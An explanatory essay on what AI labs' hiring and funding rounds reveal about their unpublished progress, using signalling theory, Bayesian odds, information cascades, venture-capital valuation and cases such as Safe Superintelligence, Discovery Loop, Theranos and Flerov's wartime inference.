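# What hiring and funding reveal about an AI lab's internal progress

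## What outsiders infer from hires and funding, and how to weigh it

An AI lab's internal progress consists of the technical results it has obtained but has not published or released. Outsiders cannot observe those results, so they mostly look at which researchers join or leave the lab, and how much money it raises at what valuation. When a lab publishes nothing, hires and funding are nearly the only evidence they have. Outsiders care about undisclosed results because a lab may hold one for months before anyone else can test it, and governments, competitors and safety researchers have to plan in the meantime.

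In July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, the lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, pointed out that the lab had no product or revenue. But the press release from NVIDIA (2026) mentioned that the company had first obtained "rare access" to the lab's "closely guarded research". Two days later 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, drew the natural conclusion that Nvidia had seen the lab's research and seemed to have confirmed important progress.

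That conclusion may be right, but it combines three claims, and some could be true without the others. The first is that the lab has talent and money, which is clear from the announcement. The second is that investors expect the lab to succeed. Nvidia's investment is decent evidence for that, although Nvidia has other reasons to invest in a lab that will run its chips. The third, which is the one that matters for internal progress, is that the lab already has a result. A brilliant, well-funded team may have nothing yet, and an investor can sensibly pay a high price for a small chance of an enormous payoff. So evidence of talent or of investors' expectations needs a further argument before it counts as evidence of a result.

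### Spence's model of signalling

Economists have a standard model for this kind of inference, and it comes from the job market. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. The employer can only look at the applicant's visible traits. Some of these the applicant cannot change, and Spence called them indices. Others, such as education, the applicant can acquire at a cost, and he kept the word "signals" for these. (Here the word covers any observable act from which outsiders infer something hidden.)

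His critical assumption is that education costs good applicants less than bad ones, in money, time or effort. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. *Signaling Theory*, a review of the idea's use in management research by Connelly, Certo and colleagues, likewise describes the best signals as those that cost low-quality senders a lot and high-quality senders less.

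In Spence's numerical example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and each unit of it costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker one half. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is strong and everyone else is weak, and pays them 2 and 1 accordingly. A weak worker who got 1.5 units would earn 2, pay 1.5 and keep 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 for not studying. A strong worker would pay only 0.75 and keep 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the strong workers study, and the employer's belief turns out to be right. The same thing happens with any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1, weak workers would also gain by studying, and above 2, even strong workers would do better not to study.

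Economists now call this a separating outcome, because good and bad senders act differently and can be told apart. In a pooling outcome they act alike, so their actions don't reveal which is which. Spence did not use either term, but his model has both outcomes. For an example of pooling, suppose half the workers are weak, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is weak and that anyone with at least 0.4 is an average worker, worth 1.5. Everybody then gets 0.4 units, because a weak worker keeps 1.1 after paying for the education and a strong one keeps 1.3, while either would get only 1 without it. The employer learns nothing from the credential, and the belief that workers without it are weak survives because every applicant has it.

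That version could describe much of AI fundraising. If a lab needs a billion dollars to buy enough computers, then every serious lab has to raise a billion dollars, and doing so shows that a lab is competing but not how much progress it has made.

A signal is credible if a lab without the hidden quality would find it too expensive or too difficult to send. Sutskever's statement in the Nvidia release that the lab had research "worthy of scaling up" does not meet that standard, since a lab with only a promising hunch could easily say the same. His past work doesn't meet it either. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped build, is an index in Spence's sense, a fact that stays on his record whatever happens at his new lab. It is good evidence of talent and may justify a higher starting estimate, but it cannot vary with what the lab has found since.

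It is also easier for an employer in Spence's job market to correct mistaken beliefs, because the employer hires many people and sees how they perform. Someone watching AI labs has only a handful of cases, and the truth about each may take years to come out, if it comes out at all, so a wrong idea of what a big funding round means can last a long time.

### Who pays

The model is hard to apply to a funding round because the lab does not bear the main cost of the signal. The lab does give up shares, but a lab with nothing to show has at least as much reason to sell them at a high price as a lab with a breakthrough, and arguably more, since its shares would sell for less if investors knew the truth. Spence's example depends on a difference in cost between senders, which is missing on the lab's side.

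Investors lose their money if the lab turns out to have nothing of value. That makes a funding round closer to certification, in which a third party with something at stake vouches for a quality that others cannot see. Beatty and Ritter (1986), in *Investment banking, reputation, and underpricing of IPOs*, made a similar argument about companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A company goes public only once, so it cannot credibly promise by itself that its shares are worth more than the asking price. It has to hire an investment bank, which buyers can punish for misleading them because it will return later to sell other companies' shares.

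Researchers dispute whether venture investors certify companies in this way. *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings* (Megginson and Weiss, 1991) compared American companies that went public between 1983 and 1987 with and without venture backing, matched as closely as possible by industry and offering size. The venture-backed companies' share prices jumped significantly less when trading began, and the companies paid their underwriters smaller fees. Both findings fit the idea that buyers and banks demanded less compensation for uncertainty when a venture capitalist had already examined the company. Ljungqvist, in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists*, objected that the size of the jump can mislead, because founders who stand to lose more from a low price try harder to prevent one. Using founders' own losses as the measure, Ljungqvist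 found no effect of venture backing in data from the 1980s and 1990s.

So economists could not agree on whether investors certify even the price of a share, which the market tests within a day, and an unpublished scientific result is much harder to certify.

The type of investor also matters. *The Endorsement Effects of Corporate Venture Capital*, a study of 1,830 public offerings from 1990 to 1999, found that backing from a corporation's venture arm sent a different signal of quality from backing by an independent fund. Nvidia is a strategic investor, meaning one that also gains from the lab's purchases or technology. A chip maker that gets a customer as well as shares can justify backing a lab on weaker evidence than a fund that gets only shares. The value of any investor's backing as evidence depends on how much the investor saw and how much it would lose by being wrong, and investors'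 checks before committing money vary a great deal.

A researcher who leaves a secure post, unvested stock and a good team to join a small lab presumably believes in it. But if the lab pays enough to make up for the loss, the move mostly shows that the lab has money. Newcomers also usually have to decide before seeing much of the secret research. The people who have seen it already work there, so their decisions to stay or leave can be more informative than an arrival, though people also leave jobs over pay, quarrels and boredom.

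### How far a round should move an estimate

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that some lab has made a breakthrough, and then the lab announces a very large funding round. How much should the estimate rise? That depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the round is if the lab has made the breakthrough, divided by how probable it is if the lab has not. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form when written in odds:

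odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that 90% of labs with a breakthrough raise a large round, and so do 60% of labs without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. If the lab raises a large round, the outsider multiplies 0.25 by 1.5 to get new odds of 0.375, which is a chance of about 27%.

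In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 20 have a breakthrough. Of those 20, 18 raise a large round, as do 48 of the other 80. So only 18 of the 66 labs that raise a large round, or 27%, have a breakthrough.

If only 10% of labs without a breakthrough can raise such a round, and the other numbers stay the same, the ratio is 9, the odds become 2.25 and the chance rises to about 69% (18 labs out of 26 in the count). The whole increase comes from the lower funding rate among labs without a breakthrough, which is the half of the calculation people tend to skip. That rate is harder to judge than whether a lab with a breakthrough would attract a lot of money, and it has to come from a fair comparison group. If the founders are famous, the relevant group is labs with famous founders and no result, not start-ups in general.

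Steigenberger, Garz and Cyron (2025), in *Signaling theory in entrepreneurial fundraising and crowdfunding research*, write that academics often explain successful fundraising by signalling and can similarly overlook other explanations. Any other reason for funding, such as the founders' fame, general enthusiasm for AI or a supplier's wish for customers, raises the share of empty labs that get funded and lowers the ratio towards 1.

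In the first version, where 60% of labs without a breakthrough raise money anyway, an outsider learns more from a lab's failed attempt to raise a large round than from a successful one. Failure happens to 10% of labs with a breakthrough and 40% of labs without one, so it cuts the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 20% to about 6%. Success raises the estimate by only a few points, because most labs get funded with or without a breakthrough. Outsiders rarely hear about the failures, though, and a lab inside a large company may never need to raise a round.

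The starting estimate matters as well. If the outsider began at 5% instead of 20%, even the strong ratio of 9 would raise the chance only to about 32%. Nobody can look these percentages up, because there is no list of which labs have made secret progress. The arithmetic is still worth doing, because anyone impressed by a funding round then has to estimate how often a lab without secret progress would have raised the same money.

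### Counting the same evidence twice

News about a lab tends to arrive in clusters. If a lab raises a large sum and then hires several well-known researchers, an observer may treat the two events as separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

If hiring and funding were separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the observer could multiply them to get 2.25, which would raise the 20% chance to 36%. But famous founders attract both staff and money, and money attracts staff. For example, 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* attributes Safe Superintelligence's early success in raising about $2 billion to Sutskever's standing in the industry, at a lab that had disclosed almost none of its research. The same standing would help the lab recruit.

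The correct way to weigh the hires is to compare, among labs that have already raised the money, how often those with and without a breakthrough go on to hire stars. If the hires simply follow from the money, both kinds of lab hire stars equally often, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the chance of a breakthrough stays at 27%. The observer who said 36% has then counted one fact twice. If the hires carry a little information of their own, say a ratio of 1.2, the chance rises to about 31%.

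The nine-point error grows as more items are treated as independent. Multiplying five items with a ratio of 1.5 each takes the estimate from 20% to about 65%. But a long list of encouraging signs can easily come from a single source. If all five items go back to the founders' reputation, together they support no larger an increase than the first one alone.

### When investors copy investors

Investors also draw inferences from what others do, so a version of the same problem arises within the funding round. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when people decide one after another and each can see what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. An informational cascade starts when it becomes rational to copy earlier decisions regardless of one's own information.

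It takes surprisingly few people to start an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of work on the idea, explains it with three characters called Ann, Bob and Carol. Here they are investors looking at a lab that is equally likely to be good or empty, and each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time.

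Ann goes first and follows her hint. If she invests, Bob knows that her hint was good. If his is good too, he invests. If his is bad, the two hints cancel out, and we assume he follows his own and declines. So if both invest, Carol knows that both had good hints. She then invests even if her own hint is bad, because the two good hints outweigh it. Since she would invest either way, the next investor learns nothing from her decision. That investor is in the same position as Carol and also invests, as does everyone after.

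If each investor's hint is right 60% of the time, the formula in the survey implies that a cascade settles on the correct choice only about 69% of the time, however many people join it. If the investors had shared their hints instead of only showing their decisions, a long enough line of them would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

Ann's and Bob's investments each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), so together they raise an outsider's estimate from 20% to 36%. Carol's investment and every later one have a ratio of 1, so a round with ten backers also leaves the estimate at 36%. An outsider who counted the ten names in a press release as independent judgments would arrive at about 94%.

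The problem gets worse if information costs money, as checking a company does. In the survey's simplest version of that case, Bob doesn't pay for a hint of his own because following Ann is at least as good. Everyone behind him reasons the same way, so ten backers represent one investigation. People can also follow a well-informed leader when they have information of their own. In the 1992 paper, if the person with the most accurate information moves first, all the others follow. A respected lead investor may therefore fill up a round and make the rest of the list uninformative.

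The strongest objection to applying this model to real rounds is that Ann, Bob and Carol all pay the same price. In a competitive market, early buying pushes the price up, and later buyers need their own reasons to pay more. Bikhchandani and colleagues accept that this prevents cascades when the asset is worth the same to everyone. They add that cascades can return when it is worth different amounts to different buyers, which they consider common for illiquid assets such as private equity. A stake in an AI lab is illiquid, and it is worth more to a company that sells the lab its chips. Copying is therefore most likely among investors who join the same round at the same price. A new round at a much higher price is somewhat better evidence that an investor made a fresh assessment.

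Investors also choose how much to put in, which reveals more than whether they invest. An investor who is just following other investors might put in only a small amount. But announcements usually give only the total raised and the investors' names, so outsiders don't see most of that detail.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that a public disclosure slightly less informative than one person's private hint can break one. A late investor with much better information can too. On the most favourable reading, Nvidia's "rare access" to the research made it such an investor, and its decision to invest might have added information that the earlier names on the list did not. But the decision would have added information only if Nvidia could have seen something that would have made it decline. An investor who would have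 bought the shares anyway, for the sake of the chip orders, is in Carol's position, however much of the research it was allowed to read.

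## What investors can see and what a valuation measures

Many investors see very little of a lab's research before they buy a stake in the lab. The price also depends on things unrelated to the research, such as the cost of computing power and how much money other investors are trying to spend.

### From pitch to closing

A private funding round usually begins with a pitch, where the founders tell a venture capital firm what they want to build. An AI lab might demonstrate a model or present its scores on standard benchmarks, while a very new lab may have only its founders' past work to show. The lab chooses the examples, so a demonstration shows the model at its best and gives little idea of how often it fails.

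Most pitches don't lead to an investment. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Their 2016 working paper reports that for each deal a firm completes, it considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of about 25, discusses about eight at a partners' meeting and starts formal checks on about four.

One firm normally leads the investment and negotiates the price and main terms on which the others join. The lead has the most reason to investigate and the most power to demand answers. Its due diligence, the checks it makes before investing, might include testing the model with the firm's own questions, reading the lab's contracts for rented computing power, and calling people who have worked with the founders. In the survey, the average deal took 83 days to close and involved calls to ten references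 and 118 hours of due diligence, about three weeks' work for one person. Early-stage investors, technology specialists and Californian firms all spent less time than other firms, and many backers of AI labs are all three.

An investor with billions at stake may investigate far more, but will probably still not see everything. A lab has good reason to keep its training methods from a venture firm that may also own part of a competitor. In early 2026, Martin Casado and Sarah Wang of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz discussed their investments in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and World Labs in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*. All three companies develop their own models.

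Failed experiments are just as hard for investors to see, and investors need to know about them to judge the successes. Suppose a lab tries 20 new training methods, none of which really works, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is about 64%. An investor who sees only that result can't tell it from a real advance.

An investor also can't see whether a result will scale, meaning that it will still hold when the lab trains a much larger model. Due diligence can't settle this, because the lab itself won't know until it has paid for the larger run.

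The lead investor usually sends a term sheet setting out its offer after due diligence, but Gompers and colleagues mention that firms occasionally send one before any formal checks, to lock up a deal. Firms in the survey offered 1.7 term sheets for each deal they closed, partly because founders often had competing offers. An investor who insists on reading the training code could therefore lose a popular lab to one who doesn't. At closing, the company signs legal statements about matters such as its ownership of its technology, but it doesn't guarantee that its research will work.

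Investors can learn more once they own shares. A large shareholder can usually negotiate a right to regular accounts and budgets, while a small one may get little more than yearly accounts. A lead investor often gets a board seat, where it can question the managers about research. Casado spoke of his firm's "very privileged position on the boards of these companies", and Wang alluded to work at one of them that she couldn't discuss in public. What investors learn after the closing can inform what they do in the next round, but it can't explain the price they already paid.

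According to Casado, the strategic investment in a large AI round always comes with a big contract for computing power, which can take months to negotiate. The supplier may learn from the contract how large an experiment the lab is planning, but not how the experiment will turn out. Some suppliers see more, as Nvidia reportedly did at Safe Superintelligence.

### How investors choose

Investors give heavy weight to the management team. Gornall (2019), in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, a summary of the published survey, reports that 95% of firms called the team an important factor and 74% said the same of the product. The team was the most important factor for 47% of firms, while only 37% chose some feature of the business (its product, business model, market or industry).

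These are investors' own accounts of what they do, and the sample leans towards successful firms. It also dates from 2015 and 2016, before anyone was raising billions for a new AI lab. Investors probably give people even more weight when assessing such labs, since there is so little else to assess. The Information's *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?* pointed out that investors who back model makers with no product or revenue must be considering more than revenue projections. Wang said that every investment her firm makes in a company building its own large model starts from a view of particular founders and what they have done before.

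*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) used an experiment to test what investors respond to. It was run on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors and used to email its members about promising companies. Each email described the company's idea and could also have sections on its founders, its traction (sales or user numbers), and its current investors. AngelList normally included a section only if the facts were impressive enough, for example if the founders had studied at Stanford or worked at Google. The researchers randomly left out some of these sections, so different investors read different descriptions of the same company.

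According to their 2014 draft, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws sent 16,981 emails about 21 real start-ups to 4,494 investors over eight weeks in the summer of 2013. Investors who opened an email clicked through to the company's profile 16.5% of the time. Including the section on the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. The sections on traction and current investors had no statistically significant effect.

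The estimated effect of traction was 1.6 points, not far below the effect of the founders, so the experiment doesn't prove that investors ignore traction. The experiment also measured clicks rather than investments. Bernstein explains in *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015) that the researchers were studying "the initial filtering process", in which an investor cuts perhaps 1,000 business plans to 50 meetings. The typical company in the experiment wanted about $1.3 million, a tiny sum for an AI lab.

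The experiment provides some evidence that investors don't just copy each other. Experienced investors responded only to the section on the founders. The names of current investors attracted people who had never invested before, but had no clear effect on the rest.

Investors seem to value founders partly for their ability to carry out a plan. They might also treat founders' backgrounds as a signal of the idea's quality, because talented people with other options wouldn't waste their time on a bad idea. If this were the only reason, investors who knew the start-up's field would depend less on founders' backgrounds, since they could judge the idea for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues found that these investors responded to founders' backgrounds just as strongly as other investors did.

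If investors in AI labs think the same way, a large round mostly confirms what outsiders could already see from the founders' careers.

### Why a high price can go with a low chance of success

People often take a high valuation to mean that investors are confident. But suppose that investors value a lab at $30 billion and think it would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An investor who pays $300 million gets 1% of the lab, which would be worth $10 billion if the lab succeeded. Ignoring the time value of money and dilution (the shrinking of that 1% as the lab issues more shares), the investor breaks even if

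chance of success × $10 billion = $300 million

which gives a chance of 3%. An investor could pay this price while believing that the lab had a 97% chance of failing.

The break-even chance is lower still if investors get some money back when the lab fails. They usually have a liquidation preference, a right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. They may also recover something through a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses the lab's technology and hires its leaders without buying the lab. If investors would recover half their money on failure, they break even at about a 1.5% chance of success.

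Investors want to do better than break even. Among the surveyed firms that set a target multiple for their returns, the median was five times the money invested. To expect that return, averaged over success and failure, an investor paying this price would need the lab to have a 15% chance of success, or 30% if later rounds were going to halve the investor's stake. In either case, the investor could buy in while believing that the lab would probably fail.

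Tom Biegala, a founding partner at Bison Ventures, said in *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* (Garfinkle, 2025) that investors in AI companies were paying for the "option value" of a company becoming the next OpenAI or Anthropic. He expected many of these companies never to grow into their valuations.

The price is even less informative about whether the lab already has a result. Suppose success would be worth $1 trillion, and investors think the lab has a 10% chance of success if it has already made a breakthrough and a 2% chance if it hasn't. Then an investor who thinks there is only a 12.5% chance that the breakthrough exists would break even at a price of $30 billion. If investors came to think that success would be worth $2 trillion, the break-even price would double to $60 billion, even if no one had learned anything new about the lab.

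And the price reflects the views of those who bought. Investors who examined the lab and thought it too expensive don't affect the published figure, unless so many of them turn it down that the lab has to lower its price. Even the buyers may not think the price is right. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 91% of respondents said that "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, were overvalued. Those who had invested in a unicorn were just as likely to say so as those who hadn't.

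### What the headline figure leaves out

The valuation in a news report is normally the post-money valuation, which is the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the company's total number of shares, including the new ones. This treats every share as worth as much as the newest, although the newest often come with better rights.

Suppose a lab sells new shares amounting to 10% of the company for $1 billion, so its post-money valuation is $10 billion. The new investors have the right to get their $1 billion back before anyone else is paid. Suppose also that everyone expects a larger company to buy the lab for either $10 billion or $1 billion, with equal probability. If the lab sells for $10 billion, the new investors' 10% is worth $1 billion, and if it sells for $1 billion, they take all of it and the other shareholders get nothing. The new investors get their money back either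 way, so $1 billion is a fair price for their shares. But the company is worth only $5.5 billion on average, so the post-money valuation is 82% too high even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) estimates how far reported valuations exceed fair value. It takes the share terms of 135 American unicorns from legal filings and uses a valuation model to estimate what each class of share was worth. The reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 of them were more than 100% above it. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so were no longer unicorns.

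Some terms were very generous to new investors. In 30% of the companies, recent investors would be repaid before all others. Another 15% had promised them a minimum return if the company went public. Ordinary shares, which founders and employees usually hold, had none of these protections, and the headline price overstated their value by 56%.

That average doesn't justify cutting an AI lab's valuation by a third, because the unicorns in the sample predate the current AI boom and a lab that many investors want to back can often refuse to give them generous terms. The survey found that technology investors got weaker protections than healthcare investors, probably because they faced more competition. Comparing valuations from two rounds can still mislead if the terms changed. A lab in trouble can sometimes keep its headline valuation rising by giving new investors stronger guarantees, and outsiders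 who see only the price will think its prospects have improved.

### Why rounds grow without news

Valuations also rise when investors have more money to spend. In *Money Chasing Deals?*, published in 2000, Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found that when more money flowed into venture funds, the funds paid higher prices for new investments. The higher prices did not appear related to whether the companies eventually succeeded. The most likely explanation is that funds were competing for a limited number of attractive companies.

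A hot market can also change which companies get money. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more and had more patents. Investors seem to take bigger risks on more unusual ideas in a boom, which is good for innovation but makes an AI lab's ability to raise money weaker evidence that its idea already works.

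Fast-rising valuations sometimes follow real progress. Garfinkle gives the example of the coding company Cursor, whose valuation rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $29.3 billion a year later, and adds that several funding rounds in one year often indicate serious growth. But Cursor had a product that people could try. If a lab has released nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether a higher valuation reflects progress or a hotter market.

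AI labs also raise enormous sums because training models is expensive. Wang estimated that companies building large models typically spend 80% of the money they raise in a round on computing power. The size of a round therefore depends heavily on what the lab's next experiments will cost, whether or not its last ones worked.

The same costs can push up the valuation. About half the firms in the survey said they set a valuation from the amount they were investing and the share of the company they wanted. If a lab needs $2 billion and its investors want 20%, the valuation is $10 billion. If computing costs double and the lab needs $4 billion for the same experiments, the valuation becomes $20 billion. This rule was especially common among early-stage investors, who have the least information about a company.

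Some of the money also goes back to the investors who supplied it. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in the lab with the $30 billion valuation, and the lab spends $800 million of that on the chip maker's products. If the chip maker earns 70 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gets $560 million back, so the net cost of its stake is $440 million. That reduces its break-even chance of success from 3% to about 1.3%.

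This calculation assumes that the chip maker wouldn't have sold those chips otherwise. Casado, when asked about circular funding, said that the demand is real and that AI chips aren't sitting idle the way much of the internet's fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com boom. If he is right and the chip maker could sell every chip anyway, it gains no extra sales by investing, and its break-even chance returns to 3%. So a supplier's investment is better evidence about a lab when chips are scarce than when the supplier is struggling to sell them. Even in a shortage, though, a supplier may invest to secure a future customer or keep one away from a rival.

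### Discovery Loop's billion-dollar seed round

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded the AI company Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, whom BNN Bloomberg (2026) describes as fellow Google veterans. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, which is usually the first substantial money a company raises. The venture firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also took part, along with more than 200 individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

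If the deal took 83 days, the average in the survey, talks began around September 10, within weeks of the company's founding. The company was so new that the investors must have relied mainly on what the founders had done at Google, though they may have seen some early work before they signed.

Dean writes that the company has built its own software for running experiments and has completed more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also says that its people are at least ten times as productive as those he and his colleagues have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. An outsider can't tell from these claims what the company has achieved, because 5,000 loops could have produced a major advance or many minor bug fixes.

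*Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), an article on the investment news site HedgeCo, reports that the company didn't disclose a valuation. Without one, outsiders can't calculate how likely success would have to be for investors to break even.

Alphabet is the most interesting investor on the list because it employed the founders until the summer and knows their work better than any venture firm could. Its investment is therefore good evidence that they are capable, but much weaker evidence about what they have found since leaving. Alphabet might also have invested to stay close to former employees whose technology it could use one day.

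The 43 people on the founding team don't add much evidence of progress either. Dean says thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the company's launch, when it can hardly have had any results to attract them. The funding will probably attract more applicants. NBER's *Track Record of Startups’ Investors Draws Potential Workers* describes research that used AngelList's job site to compare the appeal of start-ups of the same quality. Job seekers were 26% more likely to click on a post and 67% more likely to apply if a highly successful investor had a stake in the company. An outsider who treats Discovery Loop's next famous hire as separate evidence of progress may therefore be counting its investors' reputations twice.

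Four founders with this record could probably have raised a very large round without any results. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the round should barely change anyone's estimate of Discovery Loop's internal progress. Dean says the company has started to share early results with a small group of companies, which may provide better evidence. If they test the technology on their own problems and then pay for it, they will have learned something that the seed investors probably couldn't.

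### Theranos and Stability AI

Investors can also fail to discover that a technology doesn't work. The blood-testing company Theranos is an extreme case. *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud* (Brennan, 2018) reports that the company raised more than $700 million from investors through what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called an elaborate fraud. In its 2018 complaint, the SEC alleged that Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, deceived investors into believing that a portable analyzer could run comprehensive tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, the analyzer could complete only a small number of tests. Theranos and Holmes settled the SEC's charges, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

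According to the Press Herald's account of the complaint, Theranos displayed its own analyzers at demonstrations but processed the samples on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes allegedly led pharmacy company executives through a room of analyzers that could not be used for clinical testing. She and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, also allegedly assured a grocery chain that their technology could perform 90% of the most common blood tests, when it could perform about a dozen.

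These retailers were business partners with plenty to lose, and they had the kind of access a strategic investor might get. Sending Theranos a blood sample and comparing its result with a hospital's might not have exposed the problem, because a correct result could have come from another manufacturer's machine. To check the Theranos analyzer, someone had to watch it run the test. An AI lab could similarly fake a demonstration by secretly passing the questions to a competitor's model, and an investor who looked only at the answers might not notice.

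Fraud on that scale is rare, and secrecy alone is no reason to suspect a lab of it. But investors can miss much simpler things. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2022. In 2023, Forbes alleged that its founder, Emad Mostaque, had misled potential investors about his own background and about partnerships with companies including Amazon. The Information's *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability* reports that one investor, when asked how investors had decided what the company was worth, repeatedly answered that they were just a "minority investor" without a board seat and didn't know everything.

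That investor had an obvious motive to claim ignorance, but the claim is believable because small holders often rely on the lead investor and have no right to see much for themselves. If the allegations were true, the investors had missed facts about a person's career and a commercial partnership, which are far easier to check than an unpublished research result.

### Reputation and technical access

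Venture investors risk their reputations as well as their money. If a firm backs a lab that has made no real progress, founders and the firm's own backers may avoid it afterwards. Beatty and Ritter's argument about investment banks applies here too, because an investor that expects to do many more deals has a reason to be careful with this one.

The penalty for backing a failure is fairly mild in venture capital, though. Firms in the survey reported that about a quarter of their investments lost money and almost 10% returned ten times what they had put in. A firm builds its reputation on that 10%, and missing the next OpenAI could hurt it more than backing several labs that fail. Concern for reputation should make investors careful about fraud and about founders who can't do the work, but it gives them much less reason to wait for proof that a long shot has already succeeded.

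Some investors do get technical access and know how to use it. Casado helps write an open-source program for displaying the kind of 3D scenes that World Labs' models generate, so he is much better placed to judge that company's work than someone who has only seen a slide deck. He also said the rumours he hears about companies whose boards his firm sits on are usually badly wrong. He has an interest in playing down unflattering gossip, but a director does know things the public doesn't.

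To judge a lab's internal progress, an investor would need to choose the test questions, confirm which model was answering them, and see how the results changed as the lab trained larger models. A full list of failed experiments would also help. An announcement that an investor had "access to the research" could mean all of this or only a few prepared demonstrations.

Existing investors' behaviour in later rounds can be informative because they have often had time to see more. In the survey, 81% of investments came with pro-rata rights, which allow an investor to take part in the next round. A firm that buys many more shares at a much higher price after two years on a lab's board does so with better information than a newcomer. But it also benefits from a high price for the shares it already owns, so the evidence is stronger if it puts in a large amount of new money. If it declines to buy,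 it may have seen something discouraging, or it may just be a small fund that can't afford the new price.

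## Nuclear secrets read from missing papers and share prices, 1942–1954

Outsiders have occasionally worked out what secret researchers were doing from public evidence alone, as in two famous cases from the early history of nuclear weapons. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers were missing from scientific journals and concluded that other countries were developing an atomic bomb. About twelve years later the American economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out which metal went into the hydrogen bomb. Both were broadly right. They had an advantage over anyone reading a funding announcement, because nobody had produced their evidence to impress them.

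### Flerov and the missing papers

Flerov was an expert on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Soviet fission research largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flerov went into the air force. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he still followed uranium research in his spare moments at the front, and he noticed that foreign articles on it had stopped appearing. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that they were missing from American, British and German journals. Flerov concluded that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons.

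Flerov wrote to scientists and officials, who mostly ignored him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a letter to his former boss, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Kurchatov didn't reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin. The New York Review of Books dates that letter to April 1942. If the West got the bomb first, Flerov warned, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

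The physicists' silence was a fairly credible, though unintended, signal, because a whole field is unlikely to give up credit for its discoveries without a serious reason. It was also hard to arrange. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues in America, Britain, France and Denmark to hold back fission results that Nazi Germany might use. The French team, led by Frédéric Joliot, published anyway. They thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also risked losing the credit, and the money for their next experiments, if others published first. Physicists did not begin holding back most of their important results until 1940.

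The silence was a sign that physicists thought their results were dangerous, but Flerov went further and concluded that a bomb was being built. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway dates Britain's decision to build a bomb to late summer 1941. President Roosevelt approved further American work that October. Someone who drew Flerov's conclusion from the silence in 1940 would therefore have been about a year too early.

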